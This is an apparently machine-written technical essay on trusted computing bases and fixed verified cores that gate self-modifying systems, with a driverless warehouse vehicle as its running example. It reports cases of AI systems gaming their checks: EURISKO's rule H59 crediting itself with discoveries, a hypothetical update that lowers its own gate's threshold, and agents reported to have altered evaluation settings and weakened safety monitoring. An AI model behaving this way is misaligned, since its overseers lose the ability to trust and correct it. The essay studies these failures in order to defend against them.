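# Small trusted computing bases and fixed roots of trust for self-modifying and runtime-assured systems

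## Trusted computing bases, roots of trust and runtime monitors

A system's trusted computing base (TCB) consists of every hardware or software component whose failure could break a stated safety or security property. Computer security engineers developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for military computers that people with different clearances had to share. It also applies to programs that rewrite their own code, and to machines that run components nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle. One way to keep such systems safe is to give a small, separately verified part of the TCB, called the fixed core, final control over which changes or actions are allowed. The system under its control cannot alter it.

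Both definitions depend on a stated property. A specification is the formal statement of the property that the core enforces or has been proved to have. Without one, nobody can say where the TCB ends, because a component can be critical to one property and irrelevant to another. For example, the code that draws a cash machine's screen may have no influence on how much money the machine dispenses, but it belongs to the TCB for the property that no customer sees another customer's balance.

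### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers distinguish trusted components from trustworthy ones. The textbook chapter *What Is Security Engineering?* follows the US National Security Agency (NSA) in defining a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In the chapter's example, an NSA employee who sells cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted, because the agency's secrets depend on him, but not trustworthy.

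Builders cannot know in advance that a component will never fail, so they rely on evidence. According to Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, engineers of the 1980s called a component trustworthy when there was evidence that it could not fail in a way that violated security. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook, sets a higher bar for whole systems. A trustworthy system does everything its users expect and nothing else, despite attacks, operator errors and faulty parts, and there is a compelling basis for believing this. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly calls for compelling evidence that a system meets its requirements.

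A component is called "trusted" because of the damage it could do, regardless of its quality. Each component in the TCB needs evidence of its quality, which is the main reason to keep the TCB small.

### The reference monitor

The classic design for a small trusted part arose because the US Air Force wanted users with different clearances to share one computer. Some of those users could write and run any program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that every known team hired to break into such systems had succeeded. A failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the result depends so heavily on who is on the team.

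Anderson proposed putting a single mechanism between subjects (users and the programs that act for them) and objects (files, programs, devices). The mechanism checks each attempted access against a table with a row for every subject and a column for every object. Each entry records whether the subject may read, write or execute the object. Anderson called the concept a reference monitor and its implementation a reference validation mechanism, but later writers mostly use "reference monitor" for both.

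The mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that could alter it could switch off the checks. It must always be invoked. Anderson argued that if designers exempt a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must be tamper-proof and analysable themselves. Finally, it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, and to be sure they have done so. The size requirement supports the other two, because without a complete analysis nobody knows whether the checks always happen and work correctly.

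Anderson tested GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several successful break-ins had already shown that the system could be tampered with.

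Certification in this scheme requires proving that an abstract model of the system is secure, then demonstrating that the real system corresponds to the model. The model serves as the specification, and neither step can show that it omits something the owner cared about. Anderson also noted that the concept assumes correct identification of users, physical protection of the equipment, protected communication lines and working hardware.

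The US government's catalogue of security controls still repeats these requirements almost word for word in *AC-25*, which CSF Tools reproduces. But none of the seven baselines on that page includes the control, so an organisation can meet any of them without having a reference monitor.

### From economy of mechanism to the Orange Book

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle of keeping a design as simple and small as possible its usual name, economy of mechanism. The principle is good advice for any software, but they stressed it for protection because errors that open forbidden paths don't show up in normal use, when users don't attempt forbidden things. Finding these errors requires reading the code line by line and inspecting the hardware, which is practical only for a small design.

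They also held that a mechanism should refuse access by default and grant it only when there is a reason to. If a designer makes a mistake in such a mechanism, it will probably refuse someone who should have access, and that person will complain. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to allow something that should have been refused, and this may go unnoticed for years.

The US Department of Defense (1985) built a rating scheme on these ideas, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and usually called the Orange Book. The scheme had to cover commercial systems as well as those designed around a security kernel, which is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. For both, it used the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) to mean all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy, whether they amounted to a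 small kernel or the entire system. The Orange Book also required that protection not depend on trusting the elements outside the TCB, a condition that is more useful to a designer than the definition.

That condition is harder to meet when engineers add protection to a finished system. The TCB then spreads over most of the system, and evaluators can only run tests, which are never exhaustive. The Department of Defense put such systems in its lower classes. For class B3, near the top of the scale, it required "significant system engineering" to minimise the TCB's complexity and to exclude modules that are not critical to protection.

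Even a correct TCB depends on people entering the right data. The Orange Book gives the example of a user's clearance. If an administrator enters the wrong one, the mechanism will work as designed but enforce the wrong policy.

### Roots of trust

A root of trust is a component that nothing else in the system checks, and trust in other parts derives from it. A system that checks its components needs one because the chain of checks has to end somewhere. A common example is a short program in read-only memory that runs when a computer starts and verifies the next program before handing over control.

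Official definitions of roots of trust mix being trusted with being trustworthy. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* contains both "a starting point that is implicitly trusted" and a longer definition that describes highly reliable components performing critical security functions. The short definition describes only a position in the system, while the long one adds a quality, reliability. Gollmann found the same shift in the glossary of the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, which defined roots of trust as components that must always behave as expected because their misbehaviour cannot be detected. That definition describes a trusted component, but the glossary then went on to the trustworthiness of the whole platform, which in Gollmann's view destroyed the distinction between trusted and trustworthy.

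The position creates an obligation for the designer, which NIST's project page *Roots of Trust* gives as the reason many designers put these functions in hardware, where malicious software cannot tamper with them. A fixed core need not be a root of trust. In many designs, a hardware root verifies the core's code at start-up, and the core then checks everything that happens afterwards.

### A small core inside a large TCB

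Suppose the fixed core is a program of five hundred lines. A compiler translates those lines into machine instructions, an operating system loads them and protects their memory, and a processor executes them. A fault in any of these can turn a rejection into an acceptance even if every line of the core is correct. On GCOS III, most of the supervisor could have overwritten such a program. NIST notes on its project page that protection rooted in software relies on that software and on all the components underneath it.

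The core and the TCB therefore have separate sizes, and anyone judging a design should ask for both. A large TCB is not necessarily bad, because it may include a popular processor or compiler in which years of heavy use have exposed faults. A new core has not yet had that scrutiny. But this evidence from experience falls well short of the complete analysis that Anderson wanted.

### Judging changes and judging actions

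Self-modification occurs when a system changes its own code, prompts, tools or learned parameters in a way that alters its later behaviour. The most literal kind is rewriting source code. A system can also replace a controller, the component that turns sensor readings into commands, and leave the rest of its code alone. Systems built on language models can edit their prompts (the written instructions that the model receives) or their tools (the programs that the model can call). A system can also retrain its weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour.

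These changes differ in how a fixed core can check them. One can try to prove properties of source code because it has a precise meaning, which English instructions lack. Retraining may change millions of numbers slightly without producing any line that a reviewer could read.

The gate is the step at which the core accepts or rejects a proposed change before it is installed. In Anderson's table, a gate controls the system's permission to write to its own code. It often relies on a checker, a program that validates evidence, such as a proof, from an untrusted party. Above all, a checker must be sound, meaning that it accepts only what is true under its rules. An unsound checker can admit a dangerous change, which is worse than losing good changes to a sound checker that rejects too much. In a theorem prover, which is software for building formal proofs, every accepted proof must pass through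 a part called the proof kernel. Designers keep the kernel small for the same reason that Anderson wanted a small monitor.

A core can also check actions. Runtime assurance means monitoring a running system and overriding an unverified component before it causes a safety violation. At each step, a decision module chooses between commands from an advanced controller, which is capable but unverified, and a simpler backup controller. It switches to the backup when the advanced controller would take the system out of the safe region. The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind. Denying access is enough to protect a file, but a vehicle keeps moving after a monitor rejects a steering command, so it needs a backup controller to supply another.

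### Why checking can be simpler than finding

A small core is useful only if judging a proposal takes less machinery than producing it, and often it takes far less. Suppose a vehicle must visit 15 shelves and return to its start within 400 metres. There are 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, possible orders, and a program that searches for a good one may be complex. A separate program can check a proposed order by confirming that every shelf appears, adding 16 distances and comparing the total with 400. This check works even if nobody understands how the search found the order. If the search program has a bug, the checks can still pass a route that is longer than necessary, but not one that misses a shelf or exceeds 400 metres.

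The advantage depends on the claim being checked. The 16 distances are not enough to show that no shorter order exists, and nobody knows a comparably short check that works in every case. Claims about a program's whole future behaviour are also hard to check, since the program will meet situations that nobody has listed. Designers can sometimes shift the difficult part to the untrusted side by requiring evidence along with the proposal. In proof-carrying code, for example, a program arrives with a proof of its own safety, and the core only has to check that proof.

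Anderson's report already contains a version of this reasoning. System builders had to worry about compilers with "trap doors", hidden ways around the protection. They could either certify the compiler or independently check the output of an uncertified one.

### The warehouse vehicle

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a driverless vehicle that carries goods between shelves in a warehouse it shares with people and other vehicles. Its route planner is a program that uses sensor readings and a map to produce steering and speed commands. The vehicle's software also writes new versions of this planner to shorten journeys and adapt to layout changes. The goal is to install these versions without waiting for a human engineer.

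The vehicle must never hit an obstacle, whether a shelf, another vehicle or a person. A first attempt at a specification is that *d*(*t*) > 0 at every time *t* while the vehicle operates, where *d*(*t*) is the distance between the vehicle's body and the nearest obstacle. A gate could check each new planner before installation. A decision module could check each command while the vehicle drives, with the planner as the advanced controller and a simple braking routine as the backup.

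## Deciding whether a self-modifying system needs a fixed core

The case for a fixed core is an invariant argument, which shows that a property true at the start remains true after every change. For the warehouse vehicle, whose software rewrites its own route planner, the argument has four premises.

1. The first version of the planner is safe.
2. The vehicle installs a new version only if the gate accepts it.
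3. The gate accepts only safe versions.
4. The gate never changes.

Every version the vehicle ever runs is therefore safe, meaning that the vehicle meets its specification, *d*(*t*) > 0, for as long as it runs that version.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 correspond, in that order, to Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be always invoked, fully analysable and tamper-proof. Premise 2 must therefore cover every way the planner could change, including a direct write to memory. The same argument works for a decision module, with "command" in place of "version".

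With a fixed gate, the safety argument for each version depends only on that version's own check, so the argument for version 8 doesn't rely on version 7 being safe. A bad planner that wrongly passes its check can do harm while it runs, but it can't make the next check easier to pass.

### When the gate can change

Suppose instead that the gate's code sits in the same memory as the planner, and an update may change both. The gate tests each candidate in simulation and requires 30 centimetres of clearance, because the sensors can be wrong by up to 20. Version 7 combines a planner that keeps 40 centimetres from everything with an edit that lowers the gate's requirement to 5 centimetres. The original gate tests the planner and correctly finds it safe. Version 8 keeps only 10 centimetres away, so it passes the edited gate but hits a shelf the first time a sensor misreads by 15.

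Every version up to the seventh was safe, and the gate correctly accepted each one. The inference from "the gate accepted version 8" to "version 8 is safe" fails because engineers had established premise 3 for the original gate, and a different gate accepted version 8.

One repair is to require each update to have both a safe planner and a sound gate. Each gate must then check that its successor is sound, which is harder than checking that a planner keeps a safe distance, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, blocks the most direct way of doing it. Premise 4 is therefore sufficient but not strictly necessary. The argument needs every gate in the series to be sound, and leaving the gate unchanged is the simplest way to meet that requirement.

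If an edit only adds conditions to the gate, the new gate accepts nothing that the old one would have refused, so it is sound if the old one was. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a system built roughly this way. Its developers write the acceptance tests for each feature before building it, and every change must also pass all the earlier tests. The suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Passing these tests does not prove that the system is safe, but at least the system does not choose them itself.

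### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program of the same name that ran into this problem. The program looked for new concepts in fields such as set theory and chip design, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. It stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so a heuristic could examine, modify or create other heuristics. Each concept or heuristic had a worth score, up to about 1,000, which reflected how useful it had been and influenced which rules the program preferred. Lenat had also made the control code modifiable, hoping the program would improve it, but this "always resulted in bugs".

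One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat could not see why, so he monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

H59 falsified the records that the scoring code used to assign credit, without changing the code itself. Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add, such as a rule that compares each claimed discovery with a log. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

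H59 need not have had a motive, because a process that keeps whatever scores well will keep a rule that raises its own score, provided the rule can change that score.

The paper describes the episode in a single paragraph and doesn't record what the protected code contained or whether a later rule bypassed it, so the case is better evidence that the problem exists than that the remedy works. EURISKO was also checked from outside the program, at least during its runs on a naval war game. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time and removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable. On another occasion, EURISKO produced a heuristic that classed all machine-made heuristics as bad and started eliminating them, but by luck it was one of the first to be eliminated.

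AI agents have since interfered with the checks on them in much less contrived settings. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) that some of its agents had changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026. ABC News reported that in October 2026 the company described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

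### How small errors add up

Premise 3 requires a gate that never accepts an unsafe version, but most gates in use, such as test suites and trained classifiers, sometimes accept one. Let δ be the chance that a given change produces an unsafe version that the gate accepts. The chance that none of *n* independent changes does this is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−δ*n*) when δ is small.

| Chance of an unsafe version per change | 100 changes | 1,000 changes | 10,000 changes |
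|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A gate that lets an unsafe version through once in a thousand changes will probably do so at least once over 1,000 changes. This rate, δ, is the share of proposals that are unsafe multiplied by the share of those that the gate misses. If 2% of proposals are unsafe and the gate misses 5% of them, δ is 0.1%. A builder can therefore lower δ by improving either the gate or the source of the proposals.

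No constant error rate δ above zero is low enough for an endless series of changes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions. First, the error rates δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, … must have a finite sum, which under independence leaves a positive chance that every version is safe. If δₙ is 0.001/*n*², for example, the sum is about 0.0016 and the chance is about 99.8%. Second, the rates at which the gate accepts safe improvements must have an infinite sum, which excludes a gate that is safe only because it rejects everything. A gate that relies on sound proofs has δ = 0 at every step, so it meets the first condition.

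A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), cites a proof that no classifier-based gate can meet both conditions when safe and unsafe changes overlap. In its experiments, every classifier gate failed, across 18 configurations. But a warehouse operator who expects 1,000 changes before scrapping the vehicle doesn't face an endless series, and a good enough classifier might keep the total risk over those 1,000 changes acceptable.

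The more serious problem with the table is that it assumes that changes are independent. This is a poor model of a system that searches, which may submit many candidates for each one it installs. If the vehicle submits 20 candidates for each change it installs, and each candidate has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and getting through, then 1,000 installed changes involve 20,000 submissions, and the chance that nothing unsafe gets through is about two in a billion.

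Searching also raises the error rate itself. Planners that keep less distance from shelves make shorter journeys, so a program that selects for short journeys will drift towards the limit of what the gate allows, where a gap in the gate matters most. EURISKO found similar gaps in the rules of a naval war game. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, from 82 to 10 for example. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Nobody had told it about this loophole or the others it found, and its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982.

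Keeping the gate's code secret helps only for a while. Moser, Frolov and colleagues point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that a program can learn to predict a hidden gate from the record of what the gate accepts and rejects. Secrecy also doesn't remove any gaps in the gate's checks.

Dependence between errors can also help the builder. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, propose a gate for learning systems that accepts a new model only if it beats the old one by a set margin on validation data (examples held back from training) and belongs to a family of models of limited complexity. If the designers fix the family and the thresholds before they look at the validation data, a single probability statement covers every model in the family, so the chance of error doesn't grow with the number of accepted changes. If they tune the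 thresholds on that data, they need fresh data. The guarantee concerns average error on data from an unchanging source, so it doesn't establish that a vehicle will never hit anything. It also requires the gate's standards to stay fixed while the model changes.

### Fixed during a change, or fixed for good

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) makes a more abstract argument for a fixed part. It argues that modification is always one thing acting on another, so the part of a system that does the modifying must stay unmodified "at least for the duration of change".

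Perrier models a self-modifying system with three operations: an update, a set of tests that tell the system's features apart, and the system's description of itself in terms of those tests. The descriptions before and after an update use the same terms if updates don't change the tests. If updates can rewrite the tests, the result generally depends on whether the system updates or describes itself first, and the system has no unconditional standard for counting its later version as the same system. Perrier observes that several existing designs avoid this by keeping something fixed. The Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove a benefit, keeps the background of its proofs fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that rewrites its own code, keeps its benchmarks fixed.

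This logical point doesn't show that any part must be permanent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a self-rewriting program can replace its kernel, the part that does the rewriting, with any other kernel in three steps. The program first writes the new kernel into its own text as inactive data, then redirects control so that the new kernel runs at the next stage, and finally overwrites the old kernel, which is inactive by then. The active kernel never rewrites itself while running, so Perrier's condition holds throughout, even though nothing of the original kernel survives. The proof guarantees that the program still works after each step, but not that the new kernel enforces the old one's rules.

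The engineering claim that the core should be permanent, small and verified therefore needs its own support. Premise 4 supports making it permanent, and premise 3 supports making it small and verified, since people can only be confident that the gate is sound if they can analyse all of it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a separate reason for fixing the specification: a safety criterion that changed to match whatever the system did would certify everything.

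### What no gate can decide

One might worry that premise 3 asks for something impossible. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The property "never performs the forbidden action" is both behavioural and non-trivial. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that, for any such property, no procedure that always finishes can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

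The proof uses programs whose safety depends on the answer to a problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. A gate that could judge every program would have to settle this conjecture and every other problem that someone could embed in the same way.

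Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to self-modification. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). If Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and certain other conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every *x* whether Φ(*x*) has the same safety status as *x*. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and argues that adding a second AI as supervisor wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to judge a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

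That conclusion is too strong for a system with a gate, which installs a candidate if the gate accepts it and otherwise keeps the current version. If the gate is sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita allows for this when discussing designs that restrict the permitted changes, and says that such designs lose some capacity for self-improvement.

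Rice's theorem rules out a gate that correctly judges every program, but not a proof that a particular program is safe. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) calls the contrary view a misreading of undecidability. A gate can refuse any planner it can't decide on within a time limit. Its only errors are then refusals of safe planners, and the old planner keeps driving. This is usually tolerable, but if the owner rebuilds the warehouse and the old planner is no longer safe there, a gate that rejects every replacement leaves the vehicle parked.

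Pérez-Acle shows that a sound gate must reject some safe programs. Consider a program that searches for evidence that would make the gate certify it, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds some. A sound gate can't certify this program, because the search could then succeed and the program would perform the forbidden action. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is safe, but the gate still rejects it. The program is only slightly longer than the gate's own checker. Moser and colleagues similarly prove that no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else, and that a gate that requires a proof of improvement will miss infinitely many real ones. Adding randomness to the gate, or a memory of earlier proposals, doesn't remove the limit.

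Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state that a program can reach. But Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. If it needed much less, a program could contain a copy of the checker, run the copy on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. So a small core that checks large programs has to reject some safe ones. This problem was rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and it mainly affects programs built to provoke it.

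A proof that the gate accepts establishes safety only if other conditions also hold. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, these include a sound checker and a consistent underlying theory, and the proof itself does not establish either one.

### What a fixed core costs

A sound gate is therefore certain to miss some improvements, but knowing that it misses infinitely many gives little indication of how many useful ones a builder would lose. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes a case where the loss looks small. An AI agent writes proofs for the theorem prover Lean, and a fixed program checks the proofs and manages the scoring. The agent may rewrite the rest of its method. It began by making one attempt per theorem, without searching or repairing failed proofs, so it had to develop any such strategy through its own rewriting.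 The core restricts the agent so little because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how the agent found it. No equally clear-cut test exists for a route planner, so a gate for planners will have to reject more changes.

The system also can't improve its own core, so a faster checker, or one that accepts more safe planners, has to come from outside. This limitation may outweigh the benefit of a fixed core where a bad version does little harm and someone can easily restore the previous one, as with a program that sorts holiday photographs. Ordinary tests are probably enough there. Where a competent person reviews every change and the system can't alter or bypass the review, the review already serves as a gate. The impossibility results of Moser and colleagues concern only fully automated gates, so they don't apply to this review, though human reviewers also make mistakes.

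A fixed core also preserves its designers' mistakes. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own supporting software, under a kernel that rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file. Two of the verifiers the operator had written were exploitable for a full iteration before the operator fixed them. The kernel stopped the agent from rewriting the verifiers but could not correct faults already in them. The operator could repair them because a fixed core is fixed only for the system it governs. Builders need a way to correct the core from outside, and they have to protect that access as carefully as the core itself, because anyone who controls it can replace the core.

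Finally, a core enforces only what someone specified. If the specification is *d*(*t*) > 0, a planner can satisfy it by never moving, as long as nothing runs into it. A planner can also satisfy it while passing a centimetre from a person at full speed or parking across a fire exit.

Gaps between the specification and what the owner wants can also widen with each accepted change. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which nobody attacks the gate and the gate applies its own criterion correctly. The gate counts how many of ten tasks a program solves within a time limit. The first version can solve all ten, but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. The score doesn't reflect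 this loss because the program was already too slow on the tasks it lost. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine checks and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

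## Choosing what goes inside the core

A small core helps only if the safety property depends on little outside it, so a builder must first find out what the property depends on. Wagner, in *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, says the TCB must be large enough that nothing outside it can violate security. Designers tend to include too little in it. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, describes a 2004 course whose students found 44 new security holes as homework, mostly in programs that people usually place outside the TCB by mistake. One hole, in a library for playing films, could let an attacker read and change the files of anyone who played a film the attacker had prepared.

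### Drawing the boundary

The following procedure finds the TCB of a given design.

1. State one property.
2. Propose a boundary and list the components inside it.
3. Assume that every component outside the boundary is hostile and that they all work together.
4. Look for a way in which they could break the property. If there is one, move the component responsible inside, or change the design so that it no longer has that power.
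5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing outside can break the property.
6. Go through the components inside. If the property would survive the failure of one of them, even with everything outside hostile, move that component out.

The property comes first because the boundary depends on it, as with the code that draws the cash machine's screen.

Step 3 assumes that all components outside the core are hostile at once because designs often include redundant components. Suppose a vehicle has two obstacle sensors, either of which can trigger the brakes. A designer who considers one failure at a time will find neither sensor critical and leave both outside the core. If both are hostile, the vehicle can't reliably detect obstacles, so at least one sensor has to be inside.

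Restricting a component does not necessarily remove it from the TCB. Bernstein gives the example of a Netscape browser helper program that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers confined it so that it could not read the disk, but an attacker who took it over could still redirect the user's connections, so its bugs mattered as much as before. Redefining the TCB on paper does not help either. *3 key considerations for your trusted compute base* describes a developer who claimed to have reduced a project's TCB to one tiny, carefully built component, although the complete Linux system around it deserved no more trust than before.

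### The warehouse vehicle's TCB

The specification so far is *d*(*t*) > 0, which means the vehicle never touches an obstacle. It fails step 3, because a hostile forklift driver can ram the vehicle and no onboard software can prevent that. Either every driver in the warehouse belongs to the TCB or the property has to change. A more useful property is that the vehicle is never moving when it touches something, so *v*(*t*) = 0 whenever *d*(*t*) = 0, where *v*(*t*) is its speed. This still requires an assumption about how fast people and other vehicles can approach. The builder should write this assumption next to the property, since someone who runs faster than assumed could cause a collision without any component failing.

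Suppose the first proposed boundary contains only the gate, the decision module and the braking routine. A hostile sensor defeats this design by reporting an empty aisle. With the sensor inside, a hostile clock can make an old reading look new. With the clock inside as well, a hostile motor controller can ignore the command to brake. A few more rounds produce this list:

| Component | How its failure could cause a collision | In the fixed core? |
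|---|---|---|
| Gate | Overwrites the decision module while installing a planner | Yes |
| Decision module | Passes on a command that leaves too little room to stop | Yes |
| Braking routine | Brakes too late or too gently | No |
| Obstacle sensor | Reports an empty aisle when someone is standing in it | No |
| Clock | Makes an old sensor reading look current | No |
| Actuator path | Ignores the brake command, or obeys commands from elsewhere | No |
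| Keys | Let a thief sign a policy file that the core will accept | Only the key that checks signatures |
| Policy file | Sets the required clearance too low | Yes |
| Compiler | Turns correct source code into machine code that skips a check | No |
| Person who signs updates | Approves a faulty core or policy file | No |
| Processor and memory protection | Let the planner write to the core's memory | No |

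The route planner, the program that writes new planners, and the server that assigns deliveries all stay outside the core. If hostile code replaces all three, the vehicle may brake constantly and deliver nothing, but it won't drive into anyone.

Whether the gate belongs in the TCB depends on the rest of the design. The decision module checks every command, whichever planner produced it, so a bad planner alone can't cause a collision. The gate is in the table because it writes to the vehicle's program storage and could damage the decision module. If the hardware limited the gate's writes to the planner's own area, step 6 would remove it from the TCB for this property. The gate would still belong in the TCB for a property that the decision module doesn't check, such as a rule that the vehicle never carries solvents through the canteen.

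### Entries that designers forget

Most designers would think to include the gate, the decision module and the brakes in the core. They are more likely to miss the policy file, the clock, the actuator path, the compiler and the person who signs.

If the policy file is unprotected, someone can change a number that the core's code reads and make the vehicle cut corners, even though the code still passes every test. *IBM's Protection of the Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* therefore includes in the TCB every file whose data a trusted program uses in a security decision, and singles out start-up files for special protection.

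Inputs of this sort are easy to overlook even in a design with an explicit boundary. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) lists what is inside and outside the TCB of PunkGo, a program that supervises AI agents on personal computers, and places the agents outside. PunkGo gives each agent a budget, but a figure in a configuration file sets the total supply. Part of the charge for running a program depends on the amount of output, which the agent reports. At the published prices, an agent that produced a megabyte of output would be charged 4,121 units if it reported that amount and 25 if it reported none. The budget therefore limits a dishonest agent only if something trusted checks the reported amount.

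A faulty clock makes the vehicle brake late. At 2 metres per second, a reading that is half a second old can overstate the distance to a shelf by a metre. The fault may come and go with the computer's load, and the log can look normal because its timestamps come from the same clock.

The actuator path consists of the wiring, network and motor controller between the decision module and the wheels. It belongs to the TCB because if another program can send commands over the same network, the vehicle can make a movement that the log records as refused. Wagner makes the same point about firewalls. A firewall can filter the traffic entering an office network only if every outside connection passes through it, so the network's layout and routing settings also belong to the TCB.

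A compiler fault is hard to trace because reviewers see nothing wrong in the source code. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2002) suggest compiling the core with several compilers and running all the resulting versions. For a core as small as theirs, someone could also compare the compiler's output with the source by hand.

The person who signs updates is easy to leave out of the trusted computing base (TCB) because system diagrams seldom include people. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* counts administrative procedures, and even documentation, as part of the TCB. If the signer approves a harmful update by mistake, automatic signature checks will accept it because its signature is valid.

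### Moving work out

Once the list is complete, the builder can try to shorten it, for example by changing the design so that a component can no longer do harm. Wagner imagines an archive that must keep every government email permanently. Saving copies on each official's computer would put all those machines and their administrators in the TCB. Printing the emails on a continuous roll of paper in a locked room reduces the TCB to the room and the printer, which must be trusted because it might run backwards and print over old messages. A ratchet that lets the roll turn in only one direction removes the printer from the TCB. Similarly, gearing that limits the vehicle to walking pace could replace software that enforces a speed limit.

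Isolation can achieve the same result. Bernstein describes a program that decompresses pictures and is confined so that it can only read the compressed picture and write the expanded image. An attacker who takes control of the program with a malformed picture can choose the resulting image, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. The route planner needs similar isolation, with a steering angle and a speed as its only outputs, so that the decision module has only two numbers to check.

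The builder can also leave difficult reasoning to untrusted code and have the core check the result. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. A verifier in the kernel first analyses each program for unsafe behaviour. Huang, Sampson and colleagues report in *SoK* that this verifier has grown to more than 22,000 lines, 11 times its original size, and has become a major source of vulnerabilities. It also rejects safe programs that it can't prove safe.

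Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed a way for the kernel's verifier to accept more programs. When the verifier cannot establish a fact it needs, it sends that fact out of the kernel as a formula. An untrusted solver of more than 500,000 lines searches for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel then verifies each step. This allowed 403 of 512 previously rejected programs to pass. The largest proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, took the checker up to about three seconds.

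Sun's design keeps a large solver out of the TCB, but the old verifier stays in, so the new checker and its supporting code still make the TCB larger. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, proposes moving the search entirely out of the TCB. A program outside the kernel would supply the difficult facts, such as what remains true on each pass through a loop, and the kernel would only check them. The prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs so far.

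Sensing is harder to move out of the core, because a program that reports a clear aisle can't supply a short proof of it. The core can still use untrusted reports that make it more cautious. If an unverified camera program reports a person, the core can brake, and a false report causes only a needless stop. The core must never use the camera program's report of a clear aisle to override its own sensor.

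Moving code out of the core can also increase the amount people have to read. Appel and colleagues built a core that checks proofs that machine code is safe. Its definitions originally left out details that a separate tool could fill in. Trusting the tool would have added about 5,000 lines to the TCB. Keeping the tool out of the TCB and trusting only its output would have meant reading 11,000 lines of definitions instead of 1,700. The team instead rewrote the definitions by hand, making every detail explicit with little repetition, which added 124 lines.

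Sometimes moving code into the core is safer than leaving it outside. Murray, Milos and Hand (2008), in *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation*, consider a calculation that runs between two privileged operations. If it runs outside the core, the core must check everything that comes back, including its own earlier result, which the outside code could have altered. The core must also handle calls that arrive out of order or not at all. On the vehicle, the core reads the sensor, something computes the distance needed to stop, and the core decides whether to brake. That computation takes only a few lines, so keeping it in the core is simpler than running it outside and checking what comes back.

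### Placing the core

The core needs its own memory and higher privileges than the code it governs. Otherwise, as Murray and colleagues explain, untrusted code can call a privileged operation directly and skip the code that checks its inputs. EURISKO's rules had this kind of access to the whole program until Lenat put some of the code out of their reach. On a vehicle, the simplest arrangement is to run the core on a separate processor, so that it shares no memory with the planner.

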